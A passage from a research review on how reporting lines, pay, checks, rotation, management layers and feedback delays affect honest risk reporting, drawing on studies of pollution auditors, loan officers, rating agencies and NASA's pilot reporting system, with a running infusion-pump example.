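Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 80 percent, to about 5 percent. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported more readings just below the soot limit than the colleges found in that range.

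Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Managers presumably expected the regulator to act on accurate reports, since it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. If the regulator had never punished plants, more accurate reports might not have reduced pollution.

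Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Argentine study. It also helps separate the effect of the auditors' circumstances from that of their character. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system. That difference is hard to explain by a firm's culture, since each firm was working under both systems in the same season.

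The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to work. A plant could still bribe its auditor if higher pay were the only change. Checks alone would leave auditors profiting from a reputation for leniency as long as plants hired them, and under random assignment alone, the fee might not cover the cost of the work.

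Higher pay alone probably didn't make auditors honest. The researchers estimate that proper sampling cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more per audit than inventing the numbers, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An auditor who switched from inventing numbers to measuring properly would therefore have ended up about 5,000 rupees worse off per audit, on average. If he took the new fee and kept inventing numbers, he would have made 26,000 rupees more than an honest auditor, so he had little reason to change unless he feared being caught. The researchers also have some evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reports in the second year, though it doesn't come from random assignment.

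Replacing the person who reports probably doesn't work as a check if the new person answers to the same client. In Argentina, the prospect of a successor made officers report honestly. Gujarat's old rules also limited audit firms to three years, but the plant chose the next auditor, who had the same reason to be lenient as the previous one.

Both studies are about mandatory reports. An auditor must record a number for each pollutant, and a loan officer must rate each firm every month. The engineer at the infusion-pump company, however, has to decide whether to report at all, and if she doesn't, there may be nothing for anyone to check.

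### Two teams in one rating agency

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) comes closest to comparing a coupled and a decoupled team inside one organization. Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) are securities backed by a pool of loans or bonds, and many lost most of their value in the 2008 financial crisis. At the agency in the study, a ratings department graded new CDOs and a surveillance department monitored them afterwards. The two had different financial incentives because the ratings department was closer to the business of winning fees from the banks that issued the securities.

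The ratings department made more favorable assumptions than the surveillance department about the same CDOs. Griffin and Tang ruled out several innocent explanations, including changes in the underlying loans, long gaps between the two departments' reports and the collapse of the market in 2007. The CDOs that the ratings department had treated most generously were more likely to be downgraded later, so the surveillance department seems to have been more accurate.

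Nobody assigned analysts to the two departments at random, so the surveillance staff may have differed in training or caution as well as in incentives. But another comparison supports the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

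The agency seems to have ignored its surveillance department's more accurate assumptions. Separation gave the agency better information, but did little to help investors who relied on the published rating.

### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation has a long-running system for people to volunteer their own mistakes, which loan ratings and pollution readings don't involve. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

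The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can suspend them, set up a national reporting program in 1975 and promised to waive penalties for most people who reported their own unintentional violations. Many pilots were still reluctant to report themselves to the FAA, and in 1976 it handed the job of receiving and analyzing reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA still waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

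The Aviation Safety Reporting System, as the program is now called, has since received well over a million reports. Because the system mostly asks people to describe their own errors, this number suggests that pilots trust it. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from moving the reports to NASA. The FAA's own version lasted less than a year, which is too short for a fair comparison, and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Some pilots also file mainly to protect themselves from a penalty, so the number of reports is weaker evidence of candor than it looks. Reports filed for that reason can still reveal hazards such as a confusing approach chart.

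The early history suggests that a promise of leniency may not be enough when it comes from the agency that imposes the penalties. The FAA had offered to waive penalties before NASA became involved. NASA's involvement let pilots report to an agency that could not punish them and had no reason to tell the FAA who they were.

### When the new recipient is also frightening

Companies have tried a similar separation for internal auditors, who look for fraud and weak controls. Auditors who report to the chief financial officer may have to accuse their own boss, so companies usually have them report to the audit committee, a group of board members who don't run the company.

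*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) reports an experiment with experienced internal auditors, which found that having them report to the audit committee instead of management could backfire. When the risk of fraud was high, auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting it to the committee than to management, and they gave lower estimates of the risk when the committee was to receive them.

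An auditor who reports to the board's audit committee still has to work with the company's managers, who may resent her for going over their heads. The committee may also ask why she didn't find the problem sooner. If it has a say in her job, she is still reporting to people who evaluate her, though they are more senior. NASA's reporting system for pilots avoids this because NASA neither employs the pilots nor tells the FAA who they are.

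The experiment used hypothetical cases, so it shows what auditors say they would conclude, not what they do in real investigations. A real audit committee may also protect its auditors over several years in ways that a short exercise can't capture. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a formal reporting line makes people feel safe.

### When a successor can't tell who was careless

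Rotation had the opposite effect at a state-owned bank in India. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied the bank's loans to farmers, who kept no accounts and paid no taxes. Officers had to judge largely by impression whether a farmer was honest and would get help from others in a bad year. Each loan was due in a single payment after exactly 12 months.

The bank moved its loan officers after about three years, so loans from an officer's last year would usually fall due under her successor. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier loans. The figure was 18 percent for the last three months and 22 percent for the last month. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that officers chose borrowers less carefully when someone else would have to collect the money. The successor had little reason to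 make an effort either, since he could blame any default on the officer who made the loan.

The default rates might instead reflect the disruption of changing officers. The researchers tested this by looking at loans that were due to pass to a successor but didn't because the officer stayed longer than planned. These loans also did worse than loans that were not expected to change hands, which suggests that officers made them carelessly. Prior relationships between officers and farmers made no difference to the effect of rotation.

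The officers were more careful when the bank had a written record that a successor could check. Near the end of their terms, they were less likely to lend to farmers whose files showed a past default. Bhowal and colleagues argue that rotation disciplines people when information is on record but lets them shirk when it is not.

Whether someone can find out about bad work while it is still clear who did it may matter more than whether the information is hard or soft. In Argentina, the computer rating contained the hard information and did not improve, while the officers' own ratings, which included soft information, improved a great deal. A new officer there could visit the firm, form her own opinion and watch whether interest payments arrived. She needed some evidence to justify a downgrade, but her suspicion could start as an impression. The Indian bank could not test an officer's impression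 of a farmer until the loan fell due a year later, and by then two people shared the blame.

Hertzberg and colleagues tested whether officers reported what they knew, while Bhowal and colleagues looked at how well officers chose borrowers. The same rotation policy could make officers report existing problems more honestly but choose new borrowers less carefully.

### What independence costs in knowledge

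People who are new to a job or work outside the organization also tend to know less. Drexler and Schoar (2014) discuss in *Do relationships matter* how loan officers get soft information through close, trusting relationships with clients, which creates a problem for the bank when an officer leaves. A borrower may have told the old officer about a falling-out with a supplier and see no reason to tell the new one. Di Maggio and Van Alstyne (2013) found in *Information Sharing, Social Norms and Performance* that job rotation at a large commercial bank destroyed this kind of knowledge about local borrowers. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025) found in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* that high staff turnover makes banks worse at producing information and increases their risk, especially when experienced staff leave.

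Outsiders may have even more trouble, because the people they are checking can decide what to show them. The Gujarat auditors depended less on goodwill, because the law required the audits and a chimney reading doesn't change if the manager dislikes the auditor. Even so, plants knew the date of each audit in advance and could run their pollution controls harder that day, and about 30 percent of plants in both groups filed no audit in a given year. An independent reviewer of the infusion pump would depend far more on cooperation, since she would need to know which tests had looked odd and whom to ask about them. Outside evaluators of AI models similarly depend on the developer for access.

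Working closely with a superior can also make reports better. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, studied reforms in 2002 and 2003 that gave loan officers at Chinese banks more authority. Internal risk ratings predicted loan outcomes better after the reforms. The ratings were also more informative when the loan officer had worked longer with the branch president who approved the loan, the kind of superior that decoupling would remove from the process.

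This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the incentive view, but the evidence is consistent if how the boss judges people also matters. Officers have reason to hide bad news if their boss dislikes it, but to look for it early if they will be held responsible for loans that fail. In Argentina, officers lost business for downgrading a firm even when the downgrade was accurate, so the bank was partly punishing them for reporting bad news. A company that can judge people by whether their reports turned out to be right may not need a separate evaluator. Judging reports this way is much easier for one-year loans than for pumps that take ten years to fail.

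### Pay without a change of judge

Pay can make reports less accurate even if the reporting line stays the same. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a bank that began to reward some of its loan officers for bringing in new loans. These officers made 31 percent more loans, and the average loan was 15 percent larger. The approved borrowers looked no different on paper, but their default rate was 24 percent higher, and the bank's statistical model could no longer predict who would default. The officers had apparently begun to ignore unfavorable impressions that would have kept them from making a loan.

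Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) found in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* that loan officers whose pay depended on loan volume manipulated even ratings that used only hard information. Officers can enter a false figure for a borrower's income if they expect nobody to check it.

A bonus for shipping the pump by June could do similar harm, no matter who reviews the engineer's performance. Neither banking study shows that removing such a bonus would restore honest reporting, because both examine the harm that volume pay does. But a company that wants accurate warnings should probably look at its bonuses before it changes its reporting lines.

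### Judge, pay or check

The table sets out what differed in the studies that tested a change of recipient, evaluator or personnel.

| Study | Who judged the reporter | Pay | Who could check the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertzberg and colleagues | The same bank as before | Unchanged | A successor | Ratings predicted default much better |
| Duflo and colleagues | No longer the plant | From a central pool, later tied to accuracy | Engineering colleges, for one reading in five | 80% fewer false reports of compliance |
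| Griffin and Tang | A different department | Different incentives | Not a feature of the comparison | Surveillance team's assumptions were less favorable and apparently more accurate |
| Norman, Rose and Rose | The board's audit committee | Unchanged | Nobody | Lower estimates of fraud risk |
| Bhowal and colleagues | The same bank as before | Unchanged | A successor, but only with past defaults on file | More defaults |

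The evidence is strongest that reports become more accurate when they might be checked. Reports improved in Argentina when a check was the only thing that changed, and a check was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. Rotating officers did harm when nobody could verify their work in time, as with the Indian crop loans. Pay probably comes second, because paying for volume can ruin reports and a check is pointless if the reporter can't afford to do the work properly. The evidence is weakest for changing only who evaluates the reporter. The rating agency's departments differed in more than their evaluators, and the internal auditors became less candid.

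Random checks are better at catching people who file many false reports than people who file one. If inspectors re-examine a random fifth of reports, an auditor who files false reports on 15 factories has only a 3.5 percent chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁵), but someone who files a single false report has an 80 percent chance of escaping. This weakness matters more for safety than for pollution, because a pump company may need to catch one false report about one faulty alarm. It would have to repeat every test on its most dangerous products.

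Some warnings also rest on one person's judgment, which nobody else can check by repeating a measurement. A second engineer could rerun the 400 alarm tests and find the three failures, but she couldn't verify her colleague's sense that the fault will get worse as batteries age. Nobody would know to look for that problem unless the first engineer spoke up. For warnings like this, being able to report to someone with no power over the reporter's career may matter more than any check, as it seems to have done for pilots.

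## Do more layers of management lose risk information?

If an engineer suspects that a fault will get worse as batteries age, the warning may have to pass through three managers who have never tested the circuit. Downs would expect it to weaken with each manager, while Sah and Stiglitz would expect each manager to forward it more readily because someone above can recheck it. Researchers have mostly tested these predictions on loans, since a bank eventually learns which ones go bad, and in one case on employees' ideas for new products. None of the studies followed a safety warning up an organization.

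### Branches that gained a manager

In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig (2019) studied a single state-owned Indian bank to avoid comparing dissimilar organizations. The bank had roughly 2,000 branches, and about 500 of them changed level between 1999 and 2006. It moved a branch up a level when the branch's combined loans and deposits exceeded a fixed cutoff over two years, and down when they fell short. A new chief executive had set the cutoffs before the study period began.

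In the smallest branches, the manager dealt with borrowers directly. After an upgrade, a more senior manager ran the branch and could approve larger loans and overrule a junior manager's decisions on small ones. Skrastins and Vig looked at first-time personal loans of less than 500,000 rupees (about $11,000), which a junior manager could approve both before and after the upgrade. They compared the change in these loans at upgraded branches with the change over the same period at branches that kept their structure.

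| Effect of one more layer | Small loans | Small and large loans together |
|---|---|---|
| Total new lending | 9.9% lower | No clear change |
| Share of money more than 60 days late within a year | 1.4 points higher | 1.3 points higher |
| Return on loans | 1.0 point lower | 0.4 points lower |
| Spread of loan sizes (middle half of loans) | About 12% narrower | About 9% narrower |

On average, 4.2 percent of the money lent was late and the return was 7 percent, so late repayment of small loans rose by about a third and returns fell by about a seventh. When Skrastins and Vig compared upgraded branches only with others in the same district and quarter, the effects were smaller. Late repayment rose by 0.9 percentage points and returns fell by 0.6. This comparison is more reliable because a bad year in one district should hurt all the branches there. The upgraded branches had shown no sign of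 diverging from the others before their upgrades.

The narrower spread of loan sizes suggests that things went wrong because officers knew less about their small borrowers after their branches gained a layer of management. When two shopkeepers have the same income, an officer who knows that one is more reliable will lend him more, but an officer who can't tell them apart will lend both about the same amount.

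The opposite happened with larger loans. Before an upgrade, the branch had to send them to a regional or higher office, and because the files went by post, a decision took about two months instead of ten days. After the upgrade, the branch could approve many of these loans itself. Its chance of making a large loan in a given quarter rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about a fifth, and the loan amounts varied more. These results fit the idea that shortening the path to a decision preserves information, though they don't measure how well the larger borrowers repaid.

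The arrival of an unfamiliar manager probably doesn't explain the damage to small loans, because the bank also moved managers between branches without changing the branches' level, and those moves had no clear effect. A shift in attention is harder to rule out. Staff at an upgraded branch had bigger customers to win and may have spent less time on small borrowers, which would have hurt small loans even if no information got lost between layers.

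Skrastins and Vig don't claim to know whether junior managers gathered less information or gathered as much but failed to pass it on. Gathering less seems more likely, because a junior manager could still approve a small loan alone. Aghion and Tirole predict this in their model for people whose superiors can overrule them. Missing information would also be harder for a safety director to notice than suppressed information, because a test that nobody ran leaves no report to find.

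Removing a layer did not, on the whole, reverse the damage. Skrastins and Vig suggest that this was because the bank was slow to move surplus staff, since labor laws made layoffs difficult and relocation cost several months of an officer's salary. When another branch in the same district gained a layer within a year, giving staff somewhere nearby to move, the downgraded branch showed signs of recovery, though most of these estimates are imprecise. A company that changes its organization chart but keeps everyone in the same offices may not restore the flow of information.

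Extra layers did less harm in states with more corruption. Skrastins and Vig measured corruption by the share of people in a Transparency International survey who had paid a bribe for banking services, usually to get a loan. Their estimates imply that in West Bengal, where 1.2 percent had paid one, an added layer raised late repayment by about 2.7 points. The effect would disappear in a state where 31 percent had paid, and in Bihar, at 39 percent, an extra layer would slightly reduce late repayment. A junior manager who takes bribes may make bad loans even if he knows his borrowers well, and a superior who can overrule him makes that harder.

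The bank as a whole may also have gained from the upgrades. Regional offices had fewer loan files to read, the bank's profits rose, and it opened branches in 43 districts where it found no existing banks. But Skrastins and Vig had no second bank to compare it with, so they draw no conclusion about the overall effect.

### Approvers who work somewhere else

The Indian data show how loans turned out but not what the people approving them had read. Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, used the loan files for all 424 corporate borrowers of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. Each file contained audited figures, such as profits and debts, and soft information that the loan officer had graded from 1 to 7, such as how professional the firm's managers were.

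The bank had five levels of approval. Loan officers could approve about a quarter of the loans themselves, and the rest went to one of the four levels above them. A manual set the level based on facts such as the size of the loan and the firm's industry, before the officer had collected most of the information. Liberti and Mian adjusted for those facts and compared files that the same officer had prepared for different levels, so their result isn't explained by better officers handling the simpler loans.

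Approvers at the top three levels gave more weight to the audited figures and less to the officer's grades than lower-level approvers did. An improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation in a firm's audited figures raised its credit limit by about 8 percent more under a high-level approver than under a low-level one. The same improvement in the officer's grades raised the limit by about 7 percent less under a high-level approver. This drop was largest for the most subjective grades, such as those for the quality of management.

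However, the change came suddenly at the third level rather than building up gradually. Approvers at the second level always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, while those at the top two levels never did. At the third level, the approver worked in the officer's branch for 17 of the 54 firms and elsewhere for the other 37. The officer's grades counted for much more when the approver was in the same branch. The sample is small, but the result suggests that working in different places does more harm than a difference in rank.

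Familiarity also seems to help. High-level approvers discounted the grades much less when the loan officer had been at the bank for at least seven years. They had probably seen enough of that officer's files to know what a 5 from him meant. At the pump company, a distant vice president would be less likely to take a new engineer's hunch seriously than an equally good hunch from an engineer with ten years' experience.

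Using less soft information doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and low levels of management. This is weak evidence that the decisions were equally good, because Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001 and sound firms failed along with unsound ones, and because the data exclude rejected applicants. Still, an approver who has never met the loan officer may be right to give the officer's opinion less weight.

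A distant approver who relies on hard information also needs the numbers to be true. In a study of nearly a quarter of a million loan applications, Berg and colleagues found that many loan officers on volume-based pay manipulated ratings, and that low performers did so more toward the end of the year. The manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. At the pump company, an engineer under pressure could rerun a failed test until the alarm worked and report only the last run. The vice president would then learn less from her precise number than from her honest hunch.

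### Reviewers who are blamed for bad loans

The strongest evidence that another layer can catch mistakes comes from mortgage lending. In *Playing the devil's advocate* (2014), Berg studied about 76,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. Applications that looked risky on paper also needed approval from a risk manager, who received a fixed salary and could expect blame if too many loans defaulted.

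Whether a loan needed a risk manager's approval depended on the borrower's rating, from 1 (best) to 12, and on the size of the loan compared with the value of the home. From May 2009, for loans of between 90 and 100 percent of the home's value, officers could approve borrowers rated 5 by themselves but needed a risk manager's approval for those rated 6. Within two years, 2.5 percent of borrowers rated 6 defaulted, compared with 4.4 percent of those rated 5, even though the worse rating implied a higher default rate.

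Berg also used a rule change in May 2009, when the bank began to require approval for some additional kinds of loan. Defaults on those loans dropped sharply, with no similar drop among the others. Both methods imply that the risk managers cut defaults by more than half. Some loan officers had altered details to keep applications below the threshold, but allowing for this only reduced the estimated effect from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

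The risk managers never met the borrowers. They worked in one city, read electronic files and questioned loan officers by phone and email. In one case, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed repairs nobody had budgeted for. The loan officer had reason to overlook the repairs, but the risk manager rejected the application. Applications from inexperienced and experienced loan officers benefited equally from review, so the risk managers probably weren't just supplying experience the officers lacked. Each risk manager worked with particular branches, which gave him a chance to learn whose word he could trust.

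The bank presumably lost some good customers as well. Of the applications that needed a risk manager's approval, 28 percent ended in a loan, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Berg calculates that the rejected loans would probably have lost money overall, but the calculation is rough because nobody can observe whether the rejected borrowers would have repaid.

A second reviewer did harm on small loans in India but a lot of good on mortgages in Europe, probably because the junior staff had different incentives. The Indian bank held its managers responsible for defaults for up to three years, even after they changed branches, so junior managers already had a good reason to avoid bad loans. Where many officers took bribes, that reason was weaker and the extra layer did less harm. The European loan officers earned more by lending more, but their reviewers had the opposite interest and could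 refuse loans.

### Inflating a report for the next reader

Stopping bad loans doesn't necessarily make reports more honest. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. A computer calculated each rating from the firm's accounts and the loan officer's answers to seven questions about matters such as the firm's management. The loan officer could then override the result. In just over three-quarters of cases, a credit officer had to approve the rating and could change it.

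Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they knew a credit officer would review them. The credit officers expected this and lowered the ratings, but not enough to offset the full increase. Experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that were hardest for reviewers to check. Review did not make the ratings more informative.

This comparison is weaker than the mortgage study. Three of the six banks required approval for more than 90 percent of their ratings, and two required it for almost none. Other differences between the banks could therefore explain part of the result. But the pattern is close to what models of reporting predict when both sides know the sender exaggerates.

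Brown and colleagues suggest that review helped less than in the mortgage study because loan officers have more discretion and more soft information when they lend to small businesses. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Berg examined whether bad loans were made, while Brown and colleagues examined how informative the ratings were. These results can differ because a risk manager can reject a doubtful loan without getting the loan officer to describe the next one accurately.

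An engineer who expects three managers to tone down her report may call a moderate fault severe. If a new colleague then describes a severe fault without exaggerating, the division head may think it is minor.

### Ideas that managers did not pass on

Lending studies mostly show how reviewers treat information that has already reached them. Reitzig and Maciejovsky studied whether managers pass information up at all, using ideas that employees of a European consumer-goods company submitted online between 2006 and 2008. A middle manager read each idea and could drop it, take it up in her own region, or send it to her superiors for use across the business. Nobody rechecked the ideas she dropped.

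Across 9,765 assessments, managers in business units with steeper hierarchies sent fewer ideas up. One more manager at the second-highest level was associated with about 10 percent fewer ideas being sent up. Steepness made no difference to how often managers kept an idea for their own region, a decision they made with colleagues of equal rank. This suggests that managers in the steeper units weren't simply harder to please.

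The field evidence is weaker than the number of assessments makes it look. The company had three main business units, and Reitzig and Maciejovsky measured hierarchy for each unit as a whole. The units also differed in size, and that or any other difference between them, such as how suitable their products were for worldwide sale, could have produced the same pattern. The researchers also had no independent ratings of the ideas, and judged quality partly by the length and wording of each proposal.

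They then ran a laboratory experiment with 60 students to find out why managers hold ideas back. In each round, a student saw ten ideas, five of them good, and could learn the exact quality of up to six. The student then chose which ideas to send to a computer-simulated boss, who in some rounds reported to another boss. Everyone earned more when the organization accepted good ideas and rejected bad ones. After 20 practice rounds, one group continued under the same rules. A second group lost 400 units of play money for sending up bad ideas, a penalty that represented fear of evaluation. A third group paid 200 units for every idea they sent up, good or bad, a charge that represented lack of control.

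In the main experiment, students who faced no extra charges sent up slightly more ideas when there was a second boss, but the difference could easily have been chance. A second boss reduced the number of ideas by about 0.1 in the group facing penalties and by about two in the group paying fees. The drop was larger in the fee-paying group because the first boss also had to pay to pass ideas on, which gave her a reason not to. Sah and Stiglitz's prediction had more support in an earlier pilot, where engineering and science students sent up more ideas when there were more superiors to recheck them.

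At face value, this weakens the argument about evaluation coupling. If people hold back because reporting is a nuisance and probably won't lead to anything, moving their annual reviews to another office won't fix either problem. It also agrees with the interviews by Milliken and her colleagues, in which more people said they stayed silent because speaking up was futile than because they feared punishment.

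But the experiment probably understates the role of fear. A student who sent up four good ideas and one bad one would lose 400 units in the penalty group and 1,000 in the fee group, so the fees may have had more effect partly because they were larger. The penalty was also a small sum taken by a simulated boss, and a test engineer who expects to lose her job has more at stake. The fee was meant to represent a feeling of powerlessness, but it is closer to the burden of paperwork.

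A good idea reflects well on everyone who forwards it, and if a manager drops it, the company loses only a possible improvement. A warning may expose a mistake by the sender or by the manager who has to forward it, so fear of evaluation should matter more for warnings. In the Japanese survey, layers were linked to lost ideas but not to lost bad news. People may try harder to get word of a serious problem through several managers than they would for a suggestion about packaging.

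The experiment is still useful to anyone designing a reporting system. If three managers each ask the engineer for a new form and another meeting, she has to report the same risk three times. A company could have her file the report once and let everyone above her read the original, which would be much easier than removing a layer of management.

### What a count of layers leaves out

People can stay silent even with no layer between them and the decision-maker, as a nurse might beside a surgeon in an operating room. Reitzig and Maciejovsky cite 1950 work by the psychologist Leon Festinger as evidence that introducing ranks into a group makes people communicate less with those above them. They also quote a 2010 review by Cameron Anderson and Courtney Brown, which found that steeper hierarchies improved group performance in some cases but not others. However, performance is an imperfect measure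 of whether people speak up. A team that obeys its leader quickly may do very well in an emergency the leader understands, but badly when only the most junior member has seen the danger.

People at the top also see their company differently from those lower down. Gibson, Birkinshaw and colleagues (2019), in *The Hierarchical Erosion Effect*, surveyed more than 4,200 employees at four levels of 38 business units and found that opinions of the company's practices became less favorable at each step down the hierarchy. The gap was smaller where executives shared strategic information widely, and units with a smaller gap grew faster. Executives choose many of these practices and may have a better experience of them, so the gap could exist even if every complaint reached them.

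Large companies have many layers where risk information could be lost. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) uses millions of online résumés to estimate that American public companies have ten layers on average. A warning does not necessarily pass through all ten, because the paper infers layers from how people move between jobs and does not observe who reports to whom about what. A test engineer may never need to write to the chief executive, and in a crisis she may be able to skip most of the ranks in between.

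Ewens and Giroud also find that hierarchies became flatter between 2016 and 2023, and that companies cut layers after adopting AI. The results from the Indian branches suggest that cutting layers may not automatically improve information, since losing a layer helped those branches little unless staff could move. The effect also depends on which managers a company removes. The company may lose nothing by removing a distant executive who only reads summaries, but could do real damage by removing the team lead who understands an engineer's judgment or the risk manager who can refuse a loan.

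### When a layer filters and when it checks

A new layer of management is most likely to weaken a warning when the warning rests on judgment, the new manager works somewhere else and doesn't know the person who raised it, and passing it on takes effort. The layer is most useful when the people below gain by letting a risk through and the new manager will be blamed if it causes harm. A line manager who wants the pump to ship by June as much as the team lead does is unlikely to be much of a check.

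The effect of a layer also depends greatly on whether it approves shipments or warnings, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies. The European risk managers could block loans but not other people's warnings about them.

The pump company could require a safety reviewer's signature on shipments and let warnings go straight to the division head. Managers in between could add comments but would not decide whether to forward the warnings. The department manager could write that the test rig has a bad cable, and the division head would see that note beside the engineer's concern about aging batteries. She would have more to read, including more false alarms. If she can't keep up, she will need someone to sort the reports, preferably someone who works near the engineers and has no stake in the June date.

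## Is risk reporting better where consequences arrive quickly?

A person who sorts warnings for a division head can learn whose to trust only by finding out which ones were right, and that takes much longer in some lines of work than in others. McEntire expects trading desks and emergency services to suffer less from distorted reports than strategic planning and research departments do, because in the first two, mistakes come to light before bad habits can spread.

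He gives no figures for any of these fields. His claim also combines several problems. A report can be wrong because its author didn't know better, didn't look, or lied. Experiments offer good evidence on how delay affects what people learn and how hard they look, but much less on whether they lie.

### Running a firm with slow results

Most research on delay and learning had used computer simulations of decision-makers, so Rahmandad and Gary (2023) tested real people. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* reports two experiments, one with general participants and one with experienced managers, in which each person ran a simulated service company.

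A conference version, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, reports results for 249 people recruited online. Every simulated quarter, they decided how much to pay the company's staff and how complex to make the work. Low pay and simple, standardized jobs worked reasonably well. High pay and skilled teamwork were 50 percent more profitable in the long run, but the company had to spend money before it saw the benefits. Each person played four practice rounds of 24 quarters, then chose a final strategy and was rewarded for finding the one that was best in the long run. The researchers randomly varied how long results took and whether chance also affected profits.

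When results took a long time to arrive, people chose lower pay and simpler jobs, and their companies did worse. When results came quickly, random noise in them did a little under half as much damage as long delays did, but it did almost none when results came slowly. Delay, noise and personal characteristics such as age and education together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in performance.

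Long delays pushed the experienced managers toward quick returns too. They were more confident than the general participants in their initial beliefs, and did worse than them when those beliefs didn't fit the task. Rahmandad and Gary suggest that managers who share beliefs may therefore all settle on the same poor strategy. By contrast, the simulated organizations in Rahmandad's earlier work, which started with no knowledge, developed widely differing routines. If every pump maker has cut the same slow battery tests, an executive who compares her company with its rivals will see nothing wrong.

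This is good evidence that delay leads people to undervalue slow investments, which would include most maintenance and safety testing. It is only indirect evidence about reporting, because the participants saw their own profits and didn't depend on anyone else for information.

### Loan officers who waited for their bonus

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, looked at how hard people search for problems when the reward comes late. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks and gave them real small-business applications that a lender had already processed. Officers judged six at a time. Four of the six borrowers had repaid on schedule, one had defaulted, and the lender had turned one down. The researchers randomly assigned officers to different bonus schemes, including these three:

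| Bonus scheme | Approves a good loan | Approves a bad loan | Refuses a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees |
| Strict | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 |
| Volume | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 |

An officer who approved all six loans would earn 120 rupees under the volume scheme and nothing under the strict one. The volume scheme raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points from the weak scheme's rate of just over 70 percent. The strict scheme led officers to read more of each file. It also seemed to make them 6 to 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had defaulted, though the lower estimate could be due to chance.

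The officers also rated each applicant from 0 to 100, knowing that the ratings wouldn't affect their bonus and that the staff running the experiment wouldn't review them. Cole and colleagues conclude that officers rated the same loans as significantly safer when their pay was more permissive, but their detailed results are less clear. Officers on volume pay gave ratings about 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly two points, higher than officers on weak pay. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual officers and loans, the gap fell to 0.006, which is almost zero. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that pay changes decisions than that it changes what people say about risk.

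In some sessions, officers had to wait 90 days for their bonus. The researchers compared how many extra sections of a file officers bought at 3 rupees each. Compared with officers on weak pay, those on strict pay bought about 1.2 more sections per loan if they got their bonus immediately, and about half a section fewer if they had to wait for the same bonus. Elsewhere in the paper, Cole and colleagues say that deferral reduced effort by 5 to 14 percent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

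Three months is a short wait compared with the years a pump alarm may take to fail. An engineer whose extra test will matter in ten years, when she may work somewhere else, has even less reason to run it. The experiment delayed the officers' money but not their knowledge of how loans turn out, so it doesn't show whether late results make people worse judges. It does show a drawback of deferring bonuses until losses have had time to appear, which regulators have often favored. A deferred bonus will reflect results better, but people may work less hard for it.

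### When experience teaches

These officers were not good at spotting loans that would default, even though results came fairly quickly. At the lender that supplied the files, more than 90 percent of defaults came within the first five months of a loan. The typical officer had ten years of experience, but they recognized only 28 percent of the loans that had defaulted. They made the right decision on 64 percent of all applications, while approving every application would have scored 67 percent. This score is a little unfair, because it treats the lender's own refusals as correct and counts a missed default as no worse than a lost customer. Their decisions would still have earned the bank a profit.

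*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) helps explain why quick results may teach so little. Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, agreed that people develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings offer valid cues and they get long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". An experienced fire commander can learn to notice the signs a burning building probably gives before it collapses, but a stock's price would already reflect any useful public information, so a trader has no such signs to learn. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust the fire commander's hunches more than the trader's, whereas McEntire groups the two together because both get results quickly.

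They also think lending is a hard field to learn from, because defaults are rare. They think algorithms should replace loan officers' judgment for personal loans.

McEntire's example of strategic planning has a similar problem. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They attribute the poor forecasts to the complexity of history, which would cause even an honest expert to fail. If a company's ten-year plans turn out badly, its planners may have misled their superiors, or they may have done as well as anyone could.

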